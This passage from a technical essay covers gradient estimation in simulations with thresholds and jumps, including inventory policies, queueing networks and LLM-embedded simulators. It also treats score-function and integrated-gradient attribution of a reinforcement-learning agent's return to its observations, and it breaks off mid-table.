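All three programs produce the same distribution, but their pathwise derivatives average 0, −1 and 1 because $X$ responds differently to $\theta$ in each program when the random numbers are held fixed. In program A, $X$ is constant until $\theta$ passes $U$, then jumps up by one, so the slope is zero on both sides of the jump. In program B with $U = 0.5$, $X$ falls from 0.17 to 0 as $\theta$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, jumps to 2, and starts falling again. Its slope is negative on both sides of the jump, although a larger $\theta$ makes $X$ larger on average. Program C joins the two branches at $X = 1$, so $X$ rises without a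 jump and the pathwise estimator is unbiased.

The average slope leaves out the effect of the jumps. A small increase $\Delta\theta$ carries $\theta$ past $U$ with probability $\Delta\theta$, so jumps occur at a rate of 1 per unit of $\theta$. Adding this rate times the size of the jump to the average slope gives 0 + 1, −1 + 2 and 1 + 0, which all equal the true derivative, 1.

The score function gives an unbiased estimate with any of the programs, because it uses only the distribution of $X$. Finite differences with common random numbers also have the right average, but in program A they become very noisy. With a step of $h = 0.01$, about 99 of every 100 pairs of runs give an estimate of 0, and the other gives 100. The variance grows like $1/h$ as $h$ shrinks, whereas at the ticket counter it stayed bounded.

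We can choose a better program for $X$ because its two ranges touch at 1, but this is not always possible. If a coin pays €5 with probability $\theta$ and nothing otherwise, no program can get from 0 to 5 without a jump, and as Fu notes, the pathwise estimator does not apply. The same problem arises when an agent either places an order or doesn't.

The other repair is to average over the random number that decides whether the jump happens, holding everything else fixed, and then differentiate. In program A, the average of $X$ given $U'$ is $\theta(1+U') + (1-\theta)U' = \theta + U'$, which has a slope of 1 in $\theta$. Simulation researchers call this *smoothed perturbation analysis*.

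The method also works for returns that record only success or failure. Suppose a project consists of several tasks in sequence and is late if it takes more than 30 days. In any single run, a tiny change in the first task's mean duration doesn't change whether the project is late, so the pathwise derivative is zero. But if the other tasks took 22 days in that run, the project is late exactly when the first task takes more than 8 days. The probability that it takes more than 8 days changes smoothly with its mean duration, so the analyst can differentiate this probability and average the derivatives over runs.

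### A shop that reorders when stock runs low

Inventory researchers call the shop's rule an $(s, S)$ policy: if the closing stock is below $s$, order enough to bring it up to $S$. Suppose a shop sells coffee by weight with $s = 20$ kg and $S = 30$ kg. Deliveries arrive overnight, and customers who find the bin empty wait for the next one. Let $D_n$ be the demand on day $n$ and $V_n$ the closing stock before any delivery. Then

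$$V_{n+1} = \begin{cases} V_n - D_{n+1} & \text{if } V_n \ge s,\\ S - D_{n+1} & \text{if } V_n < s.\end{cases}$$

This resembles Lindley's recursion, except that the two cases differ by $S - s$ at the boundary $V_n = s$.

The table shows the same four days of demand under three settings, each starting with a full bin. An asterisk marks a night when the shop orders.

| Day | Demand (kg) | $s=20$, $S=30$ | $s=20.2$, $S=30.2$ | $s=20$, $S=30.2$ |
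|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 19.9* | 20.1* | 20.1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 14.1* |
| 3 | 12.0 | 12.0* | 12.2* | 18.2* |
| 4 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Average | | 20.225 | 20.425 | 19.4 |

Raising both levels by 0.2 kg raises every closing stock by 0.2 kg and leaves the orders unchanged. The pathwise derivative of the average stock, which is 1, is therefore correct.

If only $S$ rises, the pathwise derivative is again 1, because each day's closing stock equals $S$ minus the demand since the last delivery. But the stock ends day 1 slightly above the threshold, so the shop skips an order. The four-day average falls by 0.825 kg, whereas the derivative predicts a rise of 0.2 kg.

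To repair the estimate, we need the probability that a small rise in $S$ cancels an order and the effect of cancelling one. Take a day $n$ that ended with an order, and let $\xi_n$ be the amount by which the stock exceeded $s$ that morning. Demand must have been greater than $\xi_n$. If the bin had held $\Delta$ more, the shop would have skipped the order if demand was also less than $\xi_n + \Delta$. With $f$ the probability density of a day's demand and $F(x)$ the probability that demand is at most $x$, the chance of this, given that demand exceeded $\xi_n$, is about

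$$\frac{f(\xi_n)}{1 - F(\xi_n)}\,\Delta.$$

The fraction is the *probability rate* of a changed order.

After a skipped order, the stock stands at almost exactly $s$ overnight instead of $S$. The next day's demand is certain to take it below $s$, so the shop orders that night and continues as it would have done a day earlier. Skipping an order therefore inserts one extra day, whose closing stock averages $s - E[D]$, and pushes one ordinary day off the end of the run. If the average closing stock is $\bar V$, the total over the run changes by $s - E[D] - \bar V$. Over a run of $N$ days the estimator becomes

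$$1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n:\,V_n < s} \frac{f(\xi_n)}{1-F(\xi_n)}\,\big(s - E[D] - \bar V\big),$$

which is Fu's formula. The 1 is the ordinary pathwise derivative, and the sum adds up the effects of possible changes to the orders.

If demand is exponential with a mean of 10 kg, we can check this exactly. The probability rate is then 0.1 per kilogram whatever $\xi_n$ is. The shop orders on half of all nights, and the closing stock averages 17.5 kg. Skipping an order inserts a day whose closing stock averages 10 kg, which is 7.5 kg below the overall average. The estimator therefore averages $1 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 7.5 = 0.625$, which is the true derivative. The uncorrected pathwise estimate of 1 is 60% too high.

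The correction uses the runs the analyst already has, but the analyst must also know the distribution of demand, each morning's distance from the threshold, and what a skipped order leads to. The effect of a skipped order is simple to work out in this shop because the system recovers after one day. In more complicated systems, Fu writes, the usual difficulty is estimating how a run would have continued after the change. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) similarly criticizes classical estimators for simulations with branches because they rely on manual analysis and knowledge of the problem. The score function is not an easier option here, because $s$ and $S$ are not parameters of the demand distribution, and moving them into it takes a change of variables that Fu calls non-trivial.

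### Smoothing the derivative but not the simulation

Queueing networks jump for similar reasons. Suppose two lorries approach an idle loading bay, one needing five minutes and the other an hour. If the quick lorry arrives a second before the slow one, the slow one waits almost five minutes. If the quick lorry arrives a second after the slow one, it waits almost an hour. This violates Glasserman's condition that the order of two events must not affect the resulting state. A scheduling policy adds more jumps when it switches a server from one queue to another.

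In *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control*, published in 2024, Che, Dong and Namkoong accept a small bias in order to avoid analysing each network by hand. Their simulator keeps a list of the time remaining until each possible event, such as an arrival or the end of a service, and the event with the least time remaining happens next. That choice has no useful derivative. A common smooth substitute, called softmin, gives event $j$, with remaining time $\tau_j$, the weight

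$$\frac{e^{-\beta\tau_j}}{\sum_l e^{-\beta\tau_l}}.$$

With $\beta = 10$ per minute, an arrival due in 0.50 minutes and a service ending in 0.52 minutes get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the service still has two minutes to run, the arrival gets almost all the weight.

Using these weights in the simulation itself worked badly because fractions of a job moved between queues and the errors accumulated. In a network with three queues, the smoothed run diverged from the true one after about a hundred events, even with $\beta = 1{,}000$. Che and colleagues therefore run the simulation exactly and use the softmin only in the backward pass, when automatic differentiation works back from the result to the inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this *straight-through estimation*.

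The policy's choices need smoothing too. While computing derivatives, Che and colleagues let a server divide its capacity between queues. A server that can process 9 jobs an hour from one queue or 15 from another might spend a third of its capacity on the first and two thirds on the second, which gives rates of 3 and 10 jobs an hour. When they evaluate the finished policy, they treat the fractions as probabilities and send the whole server to one queue.

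The softmin does a job much like that of the probability rate in the shop. Its derivative is large only when two events nearly coincide, so averaging it over many runs estimates how often a small change would swap them. The analyst needs samples of arrival and service times but not their densities. The price is a choice of $\beta$. Che and colleagues analyse a single event in the M/M/1 queue and find that the bias shrinks like $1/\beta^2$ while the variance grows like $\beta$. With the best $\beta$, the mean squared error from $B$ samples falls like $B^{-4/5}$. Central differences with independent runs manage $B^{-2/3}$. (The paper prints $B^{-1/3}$, but that doesn't follow from the bias and variance it gives.)

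The main experiment tested 10,800 settings, covering three scheduling policies, nine networks, four levels of traffic and 100 random parameter settings for each combination. Each run lasted 1,000 events. In 94.5% of the settings, the gradient (the list of derivatives with respect to all the parameters) from one pathwise run was closer in direction to the true gradient than the average from 1,000 REINFORCE runs. Closeness was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was mostly close to 1 for the pathwise runs and between about 0.2 and 0.6 for REINFORCE.

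Che and colleagues used the average of a million REINFORCE runs as the true gradient. This should be accurate enough, because if a thousand runs score 0.2, a million should score about 0.99. A more serious limitation for attribution is that cosine similarity ignores size, so an estimator that doubled every true derivative would still score 1. This hardly matters for choosing which way to adjust a policy, but attribution requires knowing how much of the return each input accounts for.

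They used the gradients to train neural-network policies and compared their method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm built on the score function, giving PPO 50 times as much data. Which method did better depended on the size of the queueing network. In one family of networks with six job classes, PPO averaged 13.6 jobs in the system, against 14.9 for the pathwise method. With 30 classes, the pathwise method did better, averaging 77.8 jobs against 83.1 for PPO.

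### Buffer sizes and heavy traffic

Che and colleagues also tested the method on buffer sizes, which are themselves thresholds. Each queue turned away new jobs once it reached its buffer size. A larger buffer rejects fewer jobs but allows longer queues. Buffer sizes are whole numbers, so the program used only the sign of each estimated derivative to move each size up or down by one. In an M/M/1 queue with a cost of 1 per waiting job per unit of time and 100 per rejected job, the buffer size started at 1, quickly reached the best value of 14, and then alternated between 14 and 15.

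Experiments on networks with 6 to 21 job classes compared the pathwise method with simultaneous perturbation of all the buffers. In the larger networks, one pathwise run per step led to lower costs than 1,000 random perturbations per step. With only 10 perturbations per step, simultaneous perturbation sometimes set several buffers to zero. In one of the two families of networks, 1,000 perturbations gave no better result than 10 once the network was large. Both runs in each perturbed pair already used common random numbers (the same arrival and service times), so the difficulty was the number of buffers.

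For a single queue, they could explain REINFORCE's poor showing mathematically. They considered an M/M/1 queue in which the policy draws a service rate at random from a narrow range and then keeps it for a run of $N$ events. Let $\rho$ be the load, the fraction of time the server is busy. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the variances of the two estimators grow like

$$\frac{1}{N(1-\rho)^4} + \frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2} \quad\text{(REINFORCE)}$$

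and no faster than

$$\frac{1}{N(1-\rho)^3} + \frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2} \quad\text{(pathwise)}.$$

The first term in each is noise from the finite run. When the load goes from 0.9 to 0.99, this noise grows 10,000-fold for REINFORCE and at most 1,000-fold for the pathwise estimator. Even the best constant return baseline leaves the REINFORCE exponent at 4. REINFORCE measures the cost at the one service rate it drew, which gives no information about slightly different rates. The pathwise estimator uses the same run to calculate how the waiting times would have changed with the rate.

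The second term comes from the random choice of service rate and is of the same order for both estimators. Once a run is much longer than $1/(1-\rho)^2$ events (10,000 at a load of 0.99), this term dominates and most of the pathwise estimator's advantage disappears. The theorem therefore explains a large gap when runs are short and the system is congested, and a smaller gap otherwise.

These methods don't help with a black-box environment, because someone has to write the network's dynamics as code that automatic differentiation can process. *QPLEX Decision Processes* (2026) also argues that getting reliable gradients from such smooth substitutes still takes a lot of computation. Its method computes gradients from an approximation to how the system's probability distribution evolves, without sampling runs.

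### Averaging over the first changed decision

Finite differences do not require differentiable code, and recent work has adapted the conditioning idea to them. Jin and Gao (2026), in *Gradient Estimation for LLM-Embedded Simulation Optimization*, study simulators in which a language model makes some of the decisions. In one of their examples, a retailer chooses its stock levels, and a language model plays the customers who find a product sold out. Each customer accepts a substitute, waits or cancels, and the choice affects the stock available to later customers. The analyst simulates the shop at two stock levels a small distance $2c$ apart, with the same arrivals and delivery times in both runs.

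Sharing those random inputs is not enough if the model draws its decisions separately in the two runs. Suppose a customer cancels with probability 0.60 in one run and 0.61 in the other, and waits otherwise. Independent draws disagree 48% of the time, and that rate stays about the same however close the two stock levels are. Jin and Gao show that the variance of the estimate then grows at least as fast as $1/c^2$ under mild conditions.

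Their first remedy is to draw the two decisions jointly. Both customers make the same choice with probability 0.99, which is the overlap between the two distributions, and they differ in the remaining 1% of cases. Each run still follows its own correct probabilities. The variance then grows only as $1/c$, the same rate as in program A above and for the same reason. Disagreements are rare, but dividing their effect by a small distance makes it very large.

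The second remedy averages over whether a disagreement happens. The program runs a pair of simulations in which all decisions agree, and records the probability of disagreement at each decision along the way. It then picks one decision, with the likelier places for a first disagreement having a higher chance, returns to the saved state just before it, forces the two choices to differ, and simulates to the end. If $W$ is the probability that all decisions agree, $\Delta_0$ the difference in cost between the runs that agree and $\Delta_1$ the difference after the forced disagreement, the estimate is

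$$\frac{W\Delta_0 + (1-W)\,\Delta_1}{2c}.$$

When the probabilities change smoothly with the stock levels, $1-W$ and $\Delta_0$ both shrink in proportion to $c$, so the variance stays bounded when we divide by $2c$. As in the coffee shop example, one term covers what changes when all the decisions stay the same, and the other covers the possibility that a decision changes.

This method doesn't need access to the internals of the simulator or the language model, but it needs the probabilities of the model's possible choices, the ability to restart from a saved state, and control of the other random inputs. It can also need almost twice as many model evaluations as an ordinary pair of runs. *GradInf* (Arya and colleagues, 2026) splits runs at the first divergence in a similar way and treats gradient estimation as a problem of probabilistic inference. Using a 25-router packet queue as an example,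 it recovers established estimators and derives new ones with lower variance.

### A gauge that only triggers an order

An agent with a threshold can make the pathwise derivative with respect to an observation vanish completely. Suppose the coffee shop's agent reads a gauge at closing time and phones the supplier if the reading is below 20 kg. The supplier's driver then fills the bin to 30 kg, whatever the gauge says. If the gauge reads $d$ kilograms too high every day, the closing stock follows

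$$V_{n+1} = \begin{cases} V_n - D_{n+1} & \text{if } V_n + d \ge 20,\\ 30 - D_{n+1} & \text{if } V_n + d < 20.\end{cases}$$

The error $d$ appears only in the conditions. In almost every run, a tiny change in $d$ changes no order, so the pathwise derivative is zero. But a gauge that reads 1 kg too high lowers the average closing stock from 17.5 kg to about 17.1 kg, and the true derivative of that average at $d = 0$ is −0.375. The whole effect comes from skipped orders, which contribute $0.5 \times 0.1 \times (-7.5) = -0.375$. Any return that includes the cost of holding stock or of keeping customers waiting therefore depends on the gauge.

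The pathwise estimator would be correct if the agent also told the driver how much to bring, namely 30 kg minus the reading. The error would then lower both the threshold and the refill level by $d$. The whole path would shift down by the same amount, and the derivative of the average stock would be −1, which matches the pathwise estimate.

For the gauge that only triggers orders, the analyst can get the missing term without knowing the distribution of demand. In the shop's records, one closing reading in twenty lies between 20 and 21 kg, so readings near the threshold have a density of 0.05 per kilogram. The analyst then runs the shop from a closing stock of 20 kg, once with an order that night and once without. Skipping the order changes the summed closing stock by −7.5, and multiplying this by the density again gives −0.375. This works because the threshold is part of the agent's rule,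 which the analyst knows, rather than part of the environment.

Attributing a single day's return to a single reading is a different problem, because the reading is fixed and randomness no longer affects which side of the threshold it falls on. Suppose the warehouse has 20 units on the shelf, and its controller now orders 40 units whenever the gauge reads below 25 and none otherwise. The expected cost is €178 for any reading below 25 and €322 otherwise. The derivative of $J(d)$ at the actual reading of 20 is therefore zero, and the pathwise estimate of zero is correct but useless for attribution. The actual reading saves the warehouse €144 compared with a reference reading of 30, but integrated gradients would average a slope of zero and attribute nothing to the gauge.

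Straight-through smoothing would give the gauge a nonzero but unreliable slope, because it values the whole order using the slope of the cost at the order size in that run. When the controller orders 40 units, one more unit would save €1.40, so the method values the order at 40 × €1.40 = €56. When the controller orders nothing, the first unit would save €5.80, so the method values the order at 40 × €5.80 = €232. Running the warehouse at gauge readings of 20 and 30 and comparing the average costs gives the correct value, €144.

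## An agent with randomised actions: the score function applied to what it sees

With a fixed threshold of 25, the derivative of the warehouse controller's return with respect to its gauge reading was zero, but that changes if the controller randomises near the threshold. Suppose it orders its 40 units with probability $1/(1+e^{o-25})$ when the gauge reads $o$, which is 73% at a reading of 24, 50% at 25 and 27% at 26. There is still either a delivery or none each day, but the expected return is now a smooth function of the reading. The score function can estimate the slope of that function from returns alone, because the reading affects only the probability of ordering.

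### Why the environment drops out

Suppose an agent without memory is in true state $s_t$, and someone shows it $o_t + d$ instead of $o_t$. Let $\tau$ be the list of actions, states and observations from step $t$ on. Its probability is a product:

$$P_d(\tau) = \pi(a_t\mid o_t+d)\; p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\; q(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\; \pi(a_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})\cdots$$

The environment supplies the transition probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $q$ of each observation given the state. The policy supplies the terms in $\pi$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to $d$ removes every term except the first. The environment terms do not contain $d$, and neither do the later policy terms, because the agent sees its later observations unaltered. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \ln P$, the derivative of expected return at $d=0$ is

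$$\nabla_d J(0) = \sum_\tau G_t\,\nabla_d P_d(\tau)\Big|_{d=0} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t\,\nabla_{o}\ln \pi(a_t\mid o_t)\right].$$

The analyst can estimate how the expected return changes with the observation without differentiating the environment. They run the agent from $s_t$, record which action it draws, and multiply the return by the derivative of that action's log-probability with respect to the observation.

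Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the same cancellation to differentiate with respect to the policy's weights, which is how agents learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as replacing a hard question about how a system evolves with an easier one about the correlation between the score and the value of an action. The parameter does not have to be a weight. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, prove a general theorem about derivatives with respect to any input of a calculation with random steps, whatever that input represents. The formula for observations is therefore an application of a known identity. It requires action probabilities that are differentiable in the observation, but the environment's dynamics and rewards may be unknown and discontinuous.

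If we average over everything after the action, the formula becomes

$$\nabla_d J(0) = \sum_a Q(s_t,a)\,\nabla_o\,\pi(a\mid o_t).$$

The action probabilities always add up to one, so their derivatives add up to zero, and only differences between the $Q$ values matter. A part of the observation can therefore lack influence either because it doesn't change the action probabilities or because it only shifts probability between equally good actions. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) finds the same two factors in a bound on the return an agent loses when someone disturbs its observations. The bound depends on how far the disturbance moves the action probabilities and on how widely the policy's expected returns vary between states. Attribution methods that look only at the agent's outputs leave out the second factor. For example, *Reconstructing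 Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies saliency maps and integrated gradients to the outputs of reinforcement-learning agents, so a pixel that switches the agent between two equally good moves can score highly.

This form also shows why large observations are less of a problem here than for finite differences. An agent that chooses among four actions on the basis of 10,000 pixels has 10,000 derivatives, but the environment contributes only three unknown numbers to them, the differences between the four $Q$ values. Automatic differentiation supplies the rest exactly. A pixel that the policy ignores gets zero in every rollout, whereas finite differences with independent runs would give it a noisy estimate. Schulman and colleagues warn that the score function's variance often grows in proportion to the dimension of the sampled variables. Here the sampled variable is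 the action, so the warning applies to agents with large actions, such as a robot that sets twenty motors at once or a program that writes a thousand words, rather than to agents with large observations.

### One step and two features

An agent sees two features, $x = (1, 1)$, and acts once. It takes action 1 with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$, which is 0.881 here, and action 0 otherwise. The return is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, so the expected return is $\pi$. Its true gradient with respect to $x$ is $(2\pi(1-\pi),\,0) = (0.21,\,0)$.

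For the first feature, the derivative of the log-probability is $2(1-\pi) = 0.238$ if the agent takes action 1 and $-2\pi = -1.762$ if it takes action 0. Rollouts with action 1 therefore give an estimate of 0.238, and rollouts with action 0 give zero. The estimates average 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The estimate for the second feature is always zero.

Adding 10 to every return doesn't change the difference in return between the actions, so the gradient is still 0.21. But the two possible estimates are now $11 \times 0.238 = 2.62$ and $10 \times (-1.762) = -17.62$, which average 0.21 only because the large negative one is rare. The standard deviation of the estimate rises to 6.6.

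Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return corrects this problem. The table shows the effect of two choices of $b$ and the number of rollouts needed to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

| Returns for actions 1 and 0 | Baseline | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.21 | 0.08 | 60 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 0.21 | 6.6 | 430,000 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.88, the average return | 0.21 | 0.49 | 2,400 |
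| 11 and 10 | 10.12 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |

The average return is the usual choice, and Schulman and colleagues note that it generally reduces the variance a great deal. It isn't the best constant, though. If $S$ is the derivative of the log-probability, the variance is smallest at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G\,S^2]}{\mathbb{E}[S^2]},$$

which gives extra weight to the returns of rare actions, because those have the largest scores. In this example $b^*$ is 10.12, and both actions then produce an estimate of exactly 0.21. With the original returns of 1 and 0, subtracting the average return would have made matters worse, raising the standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.49. In a real environment no constant removes all the noise, since the return also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the action.

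A second theorem by Schulman and colleagues shows that a baseline may depend on anything the action does not influence, including the true state at step $t$ and everything that happened before, but not the state that follows. When every rollout starts from the same saved state, one constant is enough. When the data come from many states, the analyst needs a baseline that varies with the state, such as a learned prediction of the return.

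Estimating the baseline from the same rollouts introduces a bias. If the analyst subtracts the average of all $n$ returns from each return, that average includes the return itself, which multiplies the estimates by $1 - 1/n$. The reduction is negligible for 1,000 rollouts but is a third of the effect for groups of three. Averaging only the other $n-1$ returns avoids the problem.

### Agents that remember

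If the agent remembers what it saw, the altered observation affects later choices too, and each of those choices has its own score. Let $h_k$ be everything the agent has available when it acts at step $k$, including whatever remains of $o_t$. Without discounting, the derivative becomes

$$\nabla_d J(0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k\ge t} G_k\,\nabla_{o_t}\ln\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\right].$$

The analyst holds the sampled actions and the later observations fixed and differentiates each log-probability back through the agent's memory. The analyst then multiplies each score by $G_k$, the return from step $k$ on, because an action can't change rewards already received. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves that the terms with earlier rewards average to zero, so dropping them removes noise without adding bias. If the agent updates its memory at random, those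 draws contribute scores as well.

Leaving out the later terms can miss much of the effect. Suppose the agent in the example sees its two features once, remembers them and acts twice, earning 1 each time it takes action 1. The true derivative is 0.42, but the score of the first action alone, multiplied by the total return, averages 0.21. The input can also include past observations. Many agents that play Atari games receive the last four frames together, so a single frame enters four successive decisions and needs four score terms.

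### From a sensitivity to an attribution

To turn these gradients into an attribution, we can use integrated gradients. With observation $o$ and reference input $o'$, feature $i$ gets

$$A_i = (o_i - o'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial o_i}J\big(o' + \alpha(o - o')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return when the agent sees the observation in the brackets and the true state is unchanged. In the two-feature example with a reference of (0, 0), the agent would take action 1 half the time at the reference and 88% of the time at the actual observation. The first feature gets the whole difference, 0.38, and the second gets zero. Multiplying the gradient at (1, 1) by the input gives only 0.21, because the slope falls from 0.50 at the reference to 0.21 at (1, 1).

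The gap can be far larger. For the randomised warehouse controller, the actual reading of 20 is worth €142 a day compared with a reading of 30. The slope at 20 is about −€0.96 per unit, so multiplying it by the distance gives less than €10. Nearly all of the change in return occurs within a few units of the threshold, so the points used to approximate the integral must include some there. If the controller's threshold were ten times as sharp, ten evenly spaced points between 20 and 30 would miss most of the change and give about €19 instead of €144. An analyst can catch this mistake by running the agent at both ends of the line and checking that the attributions add up to the difference in return.

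*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published use of this idea for attribution, though it applies the idea to a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. It treats each word fragment the model writes as an action and a correct final answer as the return. It differentiates the log-probabilities with respect to the activations and integrates from a reference of zero in ten steps. A short proof in the appendix shows that the resulting attributions add up to the difference in expected return.

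The proof draws new text from the altered model at every point on the line, but the formula in their algorithm draws all the text from the unaltered model. In the two-feature example, this would give the first feature 0.50 instead of 0.38. Adding 10 to every return would raise the 0.50 to 3.78, because the score averages to zero only when the actions come from the distribution that the score describes. Subtracting the average return, roughly as Li and colleagues do, gives 0.21, which is exactly the gradient times the input, so the integration would make no difference for this policy.

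If the agent has no memory, the analyst can correct the formula without more rollouts. The observation changes the action probabilities but not the $Q$ values, so the analyst can reuse rollouts from the actual observation at every point on the line. This means multiplying each return by the probability of its action at that point and dividing by the action's probability when the agent drew it. The estimate is noisier when the two distributions differ a lot. In the example, each rollout with action 0 has a weight of 4.2 at the reference.

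When the agent has only a few possible actions and the analyst can restart from a saved state, the analyst can do better by forcing each action in turn, averaging the returns to estimate its $Q$ value, and computing everything else from the policy. For the warehouse, the analyst estimates two numbers, the expected returns with and without an order. Ordinary rollouts at a reading of 20 would give a poor estimate of the second, since the controller would skip the order on only about seven days in 1,000. Once the two numbers are known, the analyst can evaluate any number of points on the line without further runs.

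### What experiments have tested

Li and colleagues checked their rankings by intervening on the model. When they set the top-ranked internal features of a small mathematics model to zero, its accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 63.0% to 28.8%. Zeroing randomly chosen features reduced it only to 59.8%. They also switched off random groups of neurons during generation to find the neurons whose loss did the most damage, and compared these with the highest-ranked 5%. The two sets overlapped by 31%, compared with 9% for ordinary integrated gradients and 6% for a random choice.

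These results are good evidence that the return-weighted scores pick out parts that matter for the return, but they don't show that the scores are the right size. Li and colleagues also divide each return by the standard deviation within its group of three or five answers, so the scores are no longer in the units of the return. That is reasonable for ranking neurons but unsuitable for dividing a return among them. The evidence for integrating is weaker. Amplifying the neurons that the plain gradient selected gave 64.6% on the 500 problems, and the integrated version gave 65.8%. On a second test of 30 problems, the integrated version solved one more.

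As written, their formula also gives each activation only the score of the word fragment produced at the same step, although a language model can use that activation again when it produces later fragments. *Seek in the Dark* (2025) makes a similar simplification, but its purpose is to improve answers, not to explain them. It uses REINFORCE to adjust a set of internal vectors until the model's answer earns a higher reward, and it assumes that the vectors are independent of one another. *GradCuit* (2026) writes out the resulting term for each vector as the reward times the derivative of the log-probability of that vector's own word fragment. Optimisation can still work with a missing term if the adjustments raise the reward, but an attribution with a missing term leaves part of the effect unassigned.

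*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to hide the parts of an image that a fixed agent doesn't need. The network multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1 before the agent sees the image. It is trained with PPO because the reward cannot be differentiated with respect to the agent's action. The network is rewarded when the agent earns the same reward as it would with the full image, and penalised for every pixel it leaves visible. The environment resets after each one-step training episode so that the masked and unmasked agents always start from the same state.

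Yang and colleagues tried this on a simulated self-driving car that must keep to the right of its lane. A mask trained to preserve the car's actions highlighted the left and right white lines and the yellow centre line. A mask trained to preserve rewards highlighted mostly the right white line. They then removed each line from the simulated road. The car's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right line. The yellow line helped to reproduce the car's exact steering, but small changes in steering did not affect the reward. This is the case of equally good actions from the formula with $Q$ values, and the method did not require differentiating the environment.

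A mask's values show what the agent can do without, but they still don't divide the return into points for each pixel. The mask may also leave out useful information that appears twice. The road has a fixed width, so the right line alone reveals where the other lines are, and a penalty on every visible pixel favours hiding some of the lines.

### Getting enough returns for one observation

A single rollout gives one action and one return. Every feature's estimate is multiplied by that same return, so the return changes the scale of the estimates, while the pattern across features depends only on the action. An attribution made from one logged episode therefore explains the action. The return affects the pattern only when the analyst averages over rollouts with different actions.

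Those rollouts should start from the same true state. This is easy if the environment can save and restore its state, although the analyst also has to restore the agent's memory. Without resets, the analyst can pool occasions on which the agent saw the same thing, but the same gauge reading may occur on busy and quiet days, and the pooled estimate averages over both. If the observations are camera images, the same one may never occur twice. The analyst can then fit a model that predicts $Q$ from the state and the action, and use its predictions in the sum over actions. This removes most of the noise, but any error in the model carries over into the attribution.

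Li and colleagues pool their scores over different observations, averaging over a set of mathematics questions to identify neurons that matter in general rather than for a single question. Amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy on a separate test by 0.4 percentage points when they used one question and by 1.1 points when they used 50. Using 500 questions brought no further gain. They attribute the weak results with ten or fewer questions to the high variance of the gradient estimates.

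### A shift that lasts

A controller without memory contributes one score for each day the gauge reads wrongly, so if the gauge is wrong every day, the variance can grow with the length of the run, as it did for the queue. Suppose the agent with two features plays its one-step game 100 times, and someone shifts the first feature in every round. The derivative of the total return is 21. Multiplying the sum of the scores by the total return minus its average estimates this derivative with a standard deviation of 30. Dropping from each score's multiplier the rewards that came before its action reduces the standard deviation to 16. Each action affects only its own reward, and an analyst who knows this can multiply each score by that reward alone, which reduces the standard deviation to 4.9.

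Most environments are in between, with effects that last for a while and then fade. Baxter and Bartlett designed an estimator for this situation that never needs the system to return to a fresh state. It keeps a running total $z$ of the scores and lets old ones fade by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 at every step. For a lasting shift in the observation, the update is

$$z_{k+1} = \beta z_k + \nabla_o \ln\pi(a_k\mid o_k),$$

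and the estimate is the average of each reward times the value of $z$ just after the action that led to it. The result approximates the derivative of the average reward per step. A larger $\beta$ connects rewards to earlier decisions but lets in more noise. Baxter and Bartlett show that the bias is small when $1/(1-\beta)$ is longer than the time the system takes to forget its starting point, and that the variance grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\beta)$.

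Suppose the effect of a decision on later rewards shrinks by 10% at each step. The estimator then recovers 53% of the true derivative with $\beta = 0.9$, 92% with $\beta = 0.99$ and 99% with $\beta = 0.999$. For training an agent, an estimate that is too small but has the right direction is often good enough, and Baxter and Bartlett's theorem is about direction. For attribution, the underestimation does more harm because it varies between observations. Suppose two gauges have equal true derivatives, but the effects of the first halve at every step while those of the second shrink by 5%. With $\beta = 0.9$, the estimator recovers 91% of the derivative for the first gauge and 34% for the second, so it would rank the first far above the second.

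The noise can be severe, as Che and colleagues found when they used REINFORCE on queueing networks. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad (2018), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives*, report that weak derivatives had a variance several orders of magnitude lower than the score function's in a single continuing run. Their method compares the system with a copy that starts from a different state. Because a real system has no such copy, they assemble one from stretches of the recorded history, which requires neither resets nor transition probabilities. They also report that the score function works extremely well when the analyst can collect independent episodes, so the large difference in variance doesn't carry over to an attribution that restarts from a saved state.

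### Agents without randomness

An agent that always takes the same action for the same observation has no score function. Many agents randomise their actions during training but act deterministically in use, so the policy an analyst differentiates may not be the one people run. Li and colleagues, for instance, computed their attributions from randomly sampled text but ran most of their tests with the model always choosing the most likely next word fragment.

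Adding noise creates a score, but the noise has to be large enough. Suppose the original warehouse controller aims for 60 units and adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its order. If the error on a given day is $\varepsilon$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the reading is $-\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. The true derivative of the return is still −€1.40 per unit. With a baseline of −178, reaching a standard error of €0.10 takes this many days:

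| Noise in the order ($\sigma$) | Standard deviation of one estimate | Days needed |
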